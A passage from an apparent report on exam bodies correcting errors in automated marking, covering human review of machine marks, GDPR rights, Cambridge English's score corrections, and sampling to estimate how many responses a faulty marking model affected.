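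This deference makes sense when an examiner has exercised academic judgement. If Williamson is right that a machine exercises none, the reviewer has no judgement to defer to when a machine gave the 8. She should then mark the page afresh, without seeing the 8, and her mark should replace it. This would give candidates with machine marks a better chance of a changed result than candidates with human marks. That unfairness is one more reason for a person to judge every response before results come out.

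Charging for a review could also create a legal problem. When the GDPR entitles someone to human intervention after a solely automated decision, the organisation generally has to provide it free of charge. An examining body in the EU that used only a machine to mark and charged for the only human reading would struggle to justify the fee.

### Which responses to mark again

When somebody finds a fault, the examining body has to work out how many other responses it may have affected. Cambridge English could do this exactly because its system followed fixed rules, so it could apply the correct answer keys to old responses and see which marks changed. About a third of the tests with wrong marks still had the correct result, and the millions of unaffected tests did not need re-marking.

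Cambridge English first planned to raise every result that was too low but to lower only some of those that were too high. Ofqual objected that an awarding organisation should by default correct all affected results. The final corrections raised 20,602 overall scores and lowered 1,115.

Cambridge English corrected the results in both directions and offered everyone affected a refund or a free resit. That is a better way to compensate someone than leaving a false result in place, because other people rely on the score too. An employer may need to know that a nurse can understand instructions, and another candidate may have missed a place because her score was correct. There is still a humane argument for the original plan, since a candidate who receives an inflated score in good faith may already have accepted a university place. Correction can extend to withdrawing certificates, as in EAL's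 case, where eight apprentices lost theirs after being assessed against the wrong standards.

When an exam question is faulty, giving every candidate the marks for it is sometimes the right remedy. Cambridge OCR did this for a physics question, according to Education Business' *Ofqual fines Cambridge OCR for physics exam errors*. It would be a poor remedy when an automated system marks wrongly, because the question was sound and a person can still mark the candidates' answers.

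Faults in a trained model or a language model are harder to contain. Suppose a model turns out to ignore everything after a blank line, and software finds 2,000 responses with blank lines among 100,000. People should mark all 2,000 again. The body should also have people check a random sample of the other 98,000 to see whether the fault affected any others. When a sample of *n* contains no cases, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*. If people check 300 responses and find no faulty marks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or 980 responses. If they check 3,000 and again find none, the limit falls to about 0.1 per cent, or 98 responses.

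The body cannot decide which results to change by re-running a corrected model alone. If the corrected version changes 8 per cent of marks, but running the old version twice would have changed 5 per cent anyway, these figures don't show which changes come from the repair. People would have to mark the responses whose results might change, and a sample of the rest.

The body should re-mark everything if it cannot explain the fault, if errors keep turning up outside the group it first identified, or if the machine's marks are no longer a useful measure of the work. A single odd mark is not enough. Once the body knows that a fault has affected other candidates, it has to look for them rather than wait for complaints, because candidates who know the appeals system, or whose school does, are more likely to complain.
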